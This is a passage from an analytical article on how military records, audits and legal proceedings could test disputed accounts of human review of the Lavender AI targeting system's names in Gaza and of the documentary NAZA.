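One of the five published cases is a clear example of mistaken identification. On 1 April 2024 the military killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen. Troops had seen what they took to be an armed person with an aid convoy and concluded that Hamas had seized it. The charity had hired armed guards without coordinating this with the IDF. When some of the vehicles later left the agreed route, the troops struck them. The IDF removed two officers and reprimanded four commanders, but prosecutors found no reasonable suspicion of a crime and opened no criminal investigation.

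Prosecutors ordered criminal investigations into the deaths of nine Palestinians in Gaza City in January 2024, among them the child Hind Rajab, and of 15 people, including medical workers, in Tel al-Sultan in March 2025. In all three cases soldiers were reacting to vehicles they could see or were tracking. None of the cases began with a man's name on a list, so they are not evidence of how officers handled Lavender's suggestions.

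The purpose of the reviews also limits what they would uncover. The fact-finding body passes its findings to prosecutors, who ask whether there is a reasonable suspicion of a crime. The IDF told The Independent that civilian deaths generally do not raise such a suspicion "in and of themselves", which is ordinary in criminal law. But an officer who believed the list was 90 per cent accurate, and had permission to use it, could approve a strike on a mechanic without criminal intent, and prosecutors could properly close the file.

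## Records and tests that could settle the question

A prosecutor's closed file on the mechanic might still contain a record of who approved him as a target and what that person read before doing so. Only the military holds such records, and it has not said which ones it keeps, so some of those described here may not exist. But software that handles secret intelligence normally logs who opened a file and when, if only to catch leaks. Anyone investigating leaks over *NAZA* would presumably start with those logs.

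### What each account predicts

Such logs could directly test the IDF's statement, in the questions and answers at the end of its article, that for both tools a human analyst "must assess the available intelligence before a target can be proposed". The insiders say that in the first weeks of the war officers approved junior militants as targets without doing this.

| Disputed point | What the IDF's account predicts | What the insiders' account predicts for the first weeks | Where to look |
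|---|---|---|---|
| Did analysts examine the intelligence on each man? | They opened the underlying reports before proposing him | For most junior militants they listened to a voice and opened little else | Review logs |
| Did they reject names? | They rejected a share roughly in line with the list's mistakes | They rejected almost nobody except women | The decision history of each name |
| Was there evidence besides the listing? | Every file cites some | Many files cite only Lavender | The source trail behind each name |
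| Did the military relax the rule? | No order waives the examination | An instruction from about two weeks into the war does | Dated versions of the procedure, wartime orders, messages to units |
| Did another officer check? | An officer approved each name separately and sent some back | Officers approved names in quick succession without opening the intelligence | Approval records |
| Whom did the strikes hit? | Few of the men bombed as militants were anyone else | About a tenth of them were, or more | Post-strike findings |

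Both accounts could be right about different units or different months, so the records would be of little use without dates and unit names.

### Logs, sources and signatures

The best-known claim is about how long each review took, but review times are one of the weaker tests. Elliott noted in April 2024 that the IDF had not explicitly denied the 20-second reviews, so a log showing 20 seconds would support the insiders without contradicting the IDF. Times are also easy to misread, because an analyst who has followed a man for two years may need only 20 seconds, and a file may stay open for half an hour without anyone reading it.

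What the analyst opened matters more. The software may well have logged each time an analyst double-clicked on a prediction to see the information behind it. Suppose officers approved 1,000 junior militants as targets in the last week of October 2023. The insiders' main claim would be wrong for that week if somebody had opened the underlying reports on 950 of them, and right if somebody had opened the reports on only 50.

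Investigators could also use the logs to test individual accounts, such as that of the source who said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system in a day. Very few officers can have done that, so investigators should be able to find the day, and his account would look much weaker if they couldn't. The manual check behind the reported 10 per cent error rate should have left a list of several hundred names with a verdict beside each. That list would show whom the staff counted as correctly identified and what evidence they used.

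If a listing in Lavender can't be the sole basis for a target, each man's file should cite other evidence. Auditors would have to trace every citation to its source, because two reports that came from one phone count as one piece of evidence. They would also need to know when each item entered the file, since evidence added after a strike doesn't show that anyone checked the man beforehand.

An authorised officer has to approve each identification, so there should be a signature for every name. A single signature for a whole list, or 40 signatures in one minute, would mean the officer had read almost nothing.

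The lawyers' records would be less decisive. By Cox's account a missing legal review could be proper, whereas a missing signature from the verifying officer would breach the IDF's own procedure. Elliott works from IDF announcements that the air force hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that ten lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time, which would give each about 17 minutes per target, and concludes that the military obviously skipped important steps. But he also says that analysts had probably examined some of these locations, such as rocket launch sites, before the war.

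Elliott also worries about Fire Factory, another Israeli program, which two Israeli academics describe as merging target development with the choice of a weapon. Cox replies that intelligence and operations staff should work closely together. The useful record is the date when a person last examined the target before Fire Factory processed it.

Sir David Omand, a former head of Britain's surveillance agency GCHQ, gave a reason to read the rules as well as the logs. In The National (2024), he warned against "jumping to conclusions" while the Israeli military gave no independent access to its system. If things were going wrong, he said, it was because people had "the wrong rules", not because the machines were malfunctioning. The version of the Intelligence Directorate's procedure in force in late October 2023 should exist, and possibly an order that changed it.

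A written order letting officers adopt Lavender's lists would prove that they had the permission insiders described. The absence of one would be weaker evidence against the insiders, because a commander can give permission over the phone. The logs could still contain evidence of an unwritten order. If analysts in most units stopped opening files in the same week, someone probably told them to. If they stopped in only three of 30 units, local lapses would be the better explanation.

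After a strike, the military may learn whom it killed. In December 2026 i24NEWS reported that the IDF had yet to release figures for the civilians and combatants killed in the strikes at issue. Judging the identity checks would require narrower figures on how often a strike aimed at a particular man killed him and how often later evidence confirmed that he was a fighter.

The military could partly settle the question by comparing the men it bombed with its own database of armed-group members. A man missing from the database could still be a fighter. But if, for example, half of the men bombed in October 2023 were missing, and only a tenth of those bombed a year later, the military would have to explain the difference.

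### The rejection-rate test

Outsiders could learn a lot from the share of names that analysts rejected because the person was not a militant, and publishing it would reveal nothing about any particular man. Suppose that 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, which is 3,700 people, and that analysts rejected 1 per cent of the names, or 370. Even if every rejection was correct, 3,330 of the remaining 36,630 names would be wrong, or about 9.1 per cent, so the check would have lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point.

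The general rule is

share of mistakes caught ≤ share of names rejected ÷ share of names that were wrong

| Share of names rejected as non-militants | Most they can have caught if 5% of names were wrong | If 10% were wrong | If 20% were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 5% | All | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | All | All | 50% |

The rule can show that a check was bad but not that it was good. Analysts who rejected one name in ten at random would also reject 3,700 names, and 3,330 of those would be fighters. A high rejection rate is therefore little evidence of a good check until somebody examines a sample of the rejected names.

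The test also depends on the true error rate, which nobody has established. If the IDF could show that only 1 per cent of Lavender's names were wrong, a rejection rate of 1 per cent would be consistent with careful checking.

The count of analysts' rejections should leave out names that dropped off the list because someone raised the threshold, and strikes that lawyers stopped to spare civilians. It should include names that analysts discarded informally, because omitting them could understate how carefully a unit checked its targets.

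A count of the questions that analysts raised without effect would also be useful. In *The film that's dividing Israel*, Mort describes a soldier in *NAZA* who raised doubts, and an officer who replied that you must trust the system or everything will fall apart. If analysts often questioned names and their superiors approved them anyway, the fault lay with the superiors, and a rejection rate alone would not show this.

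### A fair audit

The military could estimate the true error rate by re-examining a sample of the names, provided that the reviewers did not simply repeat the original check. A fair design would look something like this:

1. Auditors draw names at random from those that officers approved, with a separate draw for each period of the war.
2. They mix in some known fighters and some people whom nobody suspected, so that reviewers can't assume every name belongs to a militant.
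3. Two reviewers judge each name separately, without seeing the software's score, the original decision or each other's answer.
4. The reviewers use evidence that the software did not have, such as a captured payroll that nobody had yet loaded, or a fresh comparison of voices.
5. They answer "fighter", "not a fighter" or "cannot tell", using a definition that the auditors fixed beforehand.

The sample need not be large. If auditors drew 400 names and found 40 errors, the estimate would be 10 per cent, with a margin of

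1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) = 0.029

or about 3 percentage points either way. On a list of 37,000 that would mean somewhere between 2,600 and 4,800 wrong names. Halving the margin would take 1,600 names. If each reviewer spent a full working day on each name, the 400 names would take a team of 20 people about two months.

The margin of error covers only chance in which names are sampled, and the reviewers' own judgement may be a bigger source of error. Suppose the two reviewers each mark 40 of the 400 men as non-fighters, but only 20 men are marked by both. The reviewers agree on 360 names, or 90 per cent, but they would agree on about 82 per cent if each had picked 40 names at random, because most names would be marked by neither. The error rate could be as low as 5 per cent, if only the men both reviewers marked are mistakes, or as high as 15 per cent, if all the men either reviewer marked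 are. An audit that reported only "10 per cent, give or take 3" would mislead readers by leaving out this wider range.

Disagreement of this kind is likely, because it is hard to establish whether a man belonged to an armed wing. Fighters in Gaza often wear no uniform. A captured membership list may be years old, or may include people who only drew a salary. A dead man's family may have reasons to deny that he fought, or to claim that he did. The bombing has also killed many of the witnesses and destroyed many of the homes and phones that a reviewer would want to examine. Reviewers should therefore be free to say that they can't tell, and the auditors should publish how often reviewers say so.

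Hindsight also complicates a review. A reviewer in 2026 might have a funeral video that no analyst could have seen in 2023, but the law judges an attacker by the information reasonably available at the time. Reviewers could therefore judge each man's case twice, first using only what the military held on the day of approval and then adding everything it has learned since. The first judgement would assess whether the analyst did the job properly, and the second would help establish how many people the military misidentified.

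The separate draws matter because an average for the whole war could hide a higher error rate in the disputed weeks. Suppose 50 of the 400 names came from October and November 2023, and 15 of those 50 and 25 of the other 350 were wrong. The overall error rate would be 10 per cent, but the rate would be 30 per cent for the early period and 7 per cent afterwards. With only 50 early names, the 30 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so auditors should draw far more names from those weeks.

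Auditors would also need the version of Lavender used in October 2023, because the current version would include the IDF's later corrections. Without a saved copy, they would have to reconstruct the list from backups or from the programs that received its names.

### Planting false names

Testers can also give analysts names that the testers know to be wrong. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto the X-ray pictures of real bags. A targeting unit could add 100 invented people to the queue, with the kinds of records that tend to lead the software to make mistakes, such as those of a teenager using a militant's old phone. If analysts rejected 20 of them, they would be catching about 20 per cent of such mistakes, give or take 8 points. Unlike the rejection-rate test, this measures the catch rate without anyone having to know how many names on the real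 list are wrong.

A planted name used to test analysts could reach a pilot. Each one would need a block that no officer could lift, and none could include a real person's address or phone number. The names would also have to be convincing, because analysts who spotted them, or knew that a test was under way, would take more care than usual.

No one can now add false names to the October 2023 queue as a test, but the old lists probably contain errors that would serve the same purpose. Some of the men listed were probably in an Israeli prison, abroad or already dead on the day an officer approved them, and Israeli records could establish this without any judgement about membership. An officer who approved the bombing of a prisoner's home had evidently not looked him up. Some men probably also appeared twice under different spellings. If officers approved a man under one spelling and rejected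 him under the other, their decisions didn't depend much on the evidence.

### Who could obtain the records

The military could run all of these tests itself. Its fact-finding body examines particular incidents for prosecutors, so it would not draw a random sample of approved names unless ordered to. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, had a good opportunity to give that order at the consultation on *NAZA* on 14 September 2026. Ben Kimon reports that the commander of Unit 8200, the air force commander and the Military Advocate General, who heads the military's legal branch, all attended. Zamir set up a team under the head of the Planning Directorate to find ways to confront what the military calls false allegations. An audit could rebut the allegations if they are false, but the orders that Ben Kimon describes concern legal measures, leaks and public diplomacy.

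The same military officials told Ben Kimon that the film was doing particular damage to Unit 8200, which works with foreign counterparts, so they had a practical reason to want the question settled. Allied intelligence services already exchange secrets with the unit, so one of them could ask for audit results in private.

Israel's High Court can order the state to answer a petition, and it can examine classified material behind closed doors. Its 2006 judgment on targeted killings required well-verified information about a person's identity and activity before an attack, and an independent investigation afterwards into how precise the identification had been. That judgment concerned civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, so the state could reply that it targets members of Hamas's armed wing on a different legal basis, as members of an organised armed group. A petitioner could answer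 that the military must verify a person's identity on either basis. Even if the petitioner won, the judges might read the logs and publish only their conclusion, but that would still be a far better check than any available now.

An information request is less useful, because Israel's freedom of information law exempts military intelligence. A request to another branch for a staffing figure might be more successful. One such figure is the number of legal advisers working on Gaza in October 2023, which Elliott hoped the IDF would one day publish.

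The State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, looks better suited to the job. The office audits the military, can demand documents from it, and can leave sensitive parts out of its published reports. It also has experience checking whether an organisation followed its own procedure, whereas a criminal prosecutor asks whether someone committed an offence.

International courts have much less power to obtain records. In January 2024 the International Court of Justice, hearing South Africa's case under the Genocide Convention, ordered Israel to preserve evidence related to the allegations. That order arguably covers targeting logs, which no one could audit if they were deleted. But the court can only ask a state to produce documents. When it asked Britain for naval orders in the Corfu Channel case in the 1940s, Britain refused on grounds of secrecy, and the judges declined to draw conclusions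 from the refusal.

The International Criminal Court and the UN Human Rights Council's commission of inquiry can establish a great deal about who died in a strike, but they are unlikely to see the record of why an analyst approved a name. The court prosecutes individuals and depends on governments to hand over evidence, and Israel is not a member. The commission has no access because Israel refuses to cooperate with it, so it works from witnesses, satellite images and published material.

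Journalists have come closer to settling the question than any official body outside Israel, helped by the leaked documents that the Guardian says it used. Abraham is still reporting. Speaking remotely to a festival audience in Amsterdam in November 2026, he said he wanted to focus on "the investigative journalism", according to Israel National News' *NAZA filmmakers claim to emphasize impact over awards* (2026). Mort has heard that a leading Israeli NGO holds further interviews of the same kind. These would be most useful if other interviewers had conducted them and if they included some officers who verified targets.

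The filmmakers also hold the unedited Hebrew recordings. Israel National News reports that The Times of Israel found errors in the subtitles. One subtitle changed an interviewee's comment about an approval figure of roughly 500 into a definite authorisation to kill 500 people for one target. Another changed a remark that "Ahmad and his entire family" were in a house into a statement that they would all die. Releasing the Hebrew transcript, with identifying details removed, would let any Hebrew speaker settle that complaint.

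### The legal steps over *NAZA*

Israeli officials have so far aimed their legal efforts at the people who made the film and took part in it. In September 2026 the culture minister, Miki Zohar, asked the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, to find out who had supplied the documents and whether anyone had used classified information unlawfully, according to i24NEWS's *Israeli Culture Minister calls for Shin Bet investigation* (2026). The Shin Bet asked the military whether it was investigating. The military had not begun an investigation or decided whether to, because officials had not seen the film, according to Columbia Journalism Review, which cites the newspaper Haaretz.

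Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu went further on 11 October, writing to the attorney general, the head of the Shin Bet and Zamir to ask for a comprehensive investigation of the participants. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu demands investigation into 'NAZA' documentary participants* lists the grounds as information-security offences, criminal defamation and harm to Israel's diplomatic and security interests. Netanyahu had already announced plans for a law raising defamation damages twentyfold and another revoking the citizenship of anyone who defames soldiers.

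The two main accusations are leaking secrets and defamation. A leak charge would require prosecutors to argue that the material was genuine. A defamation charge would require the film to be damaging and, if the defendants pleaded truth, would depend on whether it was accurate. Prosecutors could bring both charges, since a film can include real secrets and false claims. A leak trial might confirm that particular documents were authentic, even if the court heard most of the evidence in secret.

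Others want a defamation suit because it would force evidence into the open. In *Call NAZA's bluff*, Shalom Nir-Mozes (2026) urges Israel to sue even if it might lose, and tells the filmmakers to "Produce the documents." No suit over the film seems to have followed by early December 2026. There are several reasons to doubt that one would bring out the records that matter.

The first obstacle to a lawsuit would be finding a plaintiff. Israeli law does not allow a civil suit over a statement about a large group, and prosecutors need the attorney general's consent to bring a criminal case over one. Reservists who had fought in Jenin in 2002 sued the director of *Jenin, Jenin*, a documentary about the battle, and lost because the film had not singled them out. An officer who appears in the film later sued alone and won. *NAZA* gives few dates or places, so any officer would find it hard to show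 that the film is about him. The Jerusalem Post's *Force 100 soldiers implicated in Sde Teiman Affair sue IDF, police, others* reports on soldiers who sued over leaked material and a video in an unrelated detention case. Those soldiers could point to their own publicised arrests.

If a defamation case did reach trial, the filmmakers would have to prove that what they said was true, and they would ask for the military's logs. The prime minister or the defence minister could then certify that disclosure would harm state security. A Supreme Court judge can overrule such a certificate if the need for the evidence in the interest of justice outweighs the security interest in withholding it, but might still restrict who saw the material. The court would also rule only on the statements in dispute. If a plaintiff objected to the claim that soldiers killed civilians deliberately, the court might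 not need to examine how long an analyst spent on each name.

The filmmakers' own material would be easier to obtain. According to The Jerusalem Post, a district court ruled in a different case that journalistic privilege did not protect material that the journalist Omri Assenheim had refused to give the police, and the dispute was before the Supreme Court in March 2026. A similar ruling against Abraham and Szor could expose their witnesses without producing any military records. It would probably also discourage officers who verified targets from coming forward.

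Netanyahu's office said that *NAZA, The True Story*, a film made to rebut the documentary, features testimonies from soldiers, and the head of the government's public diplomacy directorate gave its makers certificates of appreciation. Soldiers who say they checked names carefully deserve a hearing as much as those who say they did not. But more testimony from either side will not show how many units checked carefully and how many did not.

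### What the military could publish safely

There are serious reasons to keep most of these records secret. A source trail could identify an informant, whom Hamas would probably kill. Fighters would learn what to avoid from a list of the features that raise a man's score. The approval records contain the names of officers who could face arrest abroad. Even a well-meant summary carries some risk, because an enemy can combine it with what he already knows. The military might also reasonably fear that critics would quote one bad figure for years without its margin of error.

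None of this applies with much force to totals from three years ago. The military could publish the following without naming a source or a target:

- How many names analysts considered in each month, and how many they rejected as non-militants.
- The share of approved names for which somebody had opened the underlying intelligence.
- The minimum number of separate sources that the procedure required for a person, with the dates of any change.
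- The results of an audit, including the sample size, the definition of a fighter, and how often reviewers disagreed or couldn't tell.
- How many verifying officers and lawyers were on duty in October 2023.

The share of known fighters whom the software fails to find should probably stay secret, because Hamas could use it to work out how many of its members had escaped notice. The rejection rate and the error rate concern people whom the software did list, and a fighter could learn almost nothing from them about how to stay off the list.

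Published totals would be much more credible if someone outside the chain of command had checked them against the logs. The State Comptroller or a retired judge with a security clearance could do this. Other militaries have released far more sensitive material under pressure. The New York Times sued for and obtained more than 1,300 of the American military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, which describe individual strikes.
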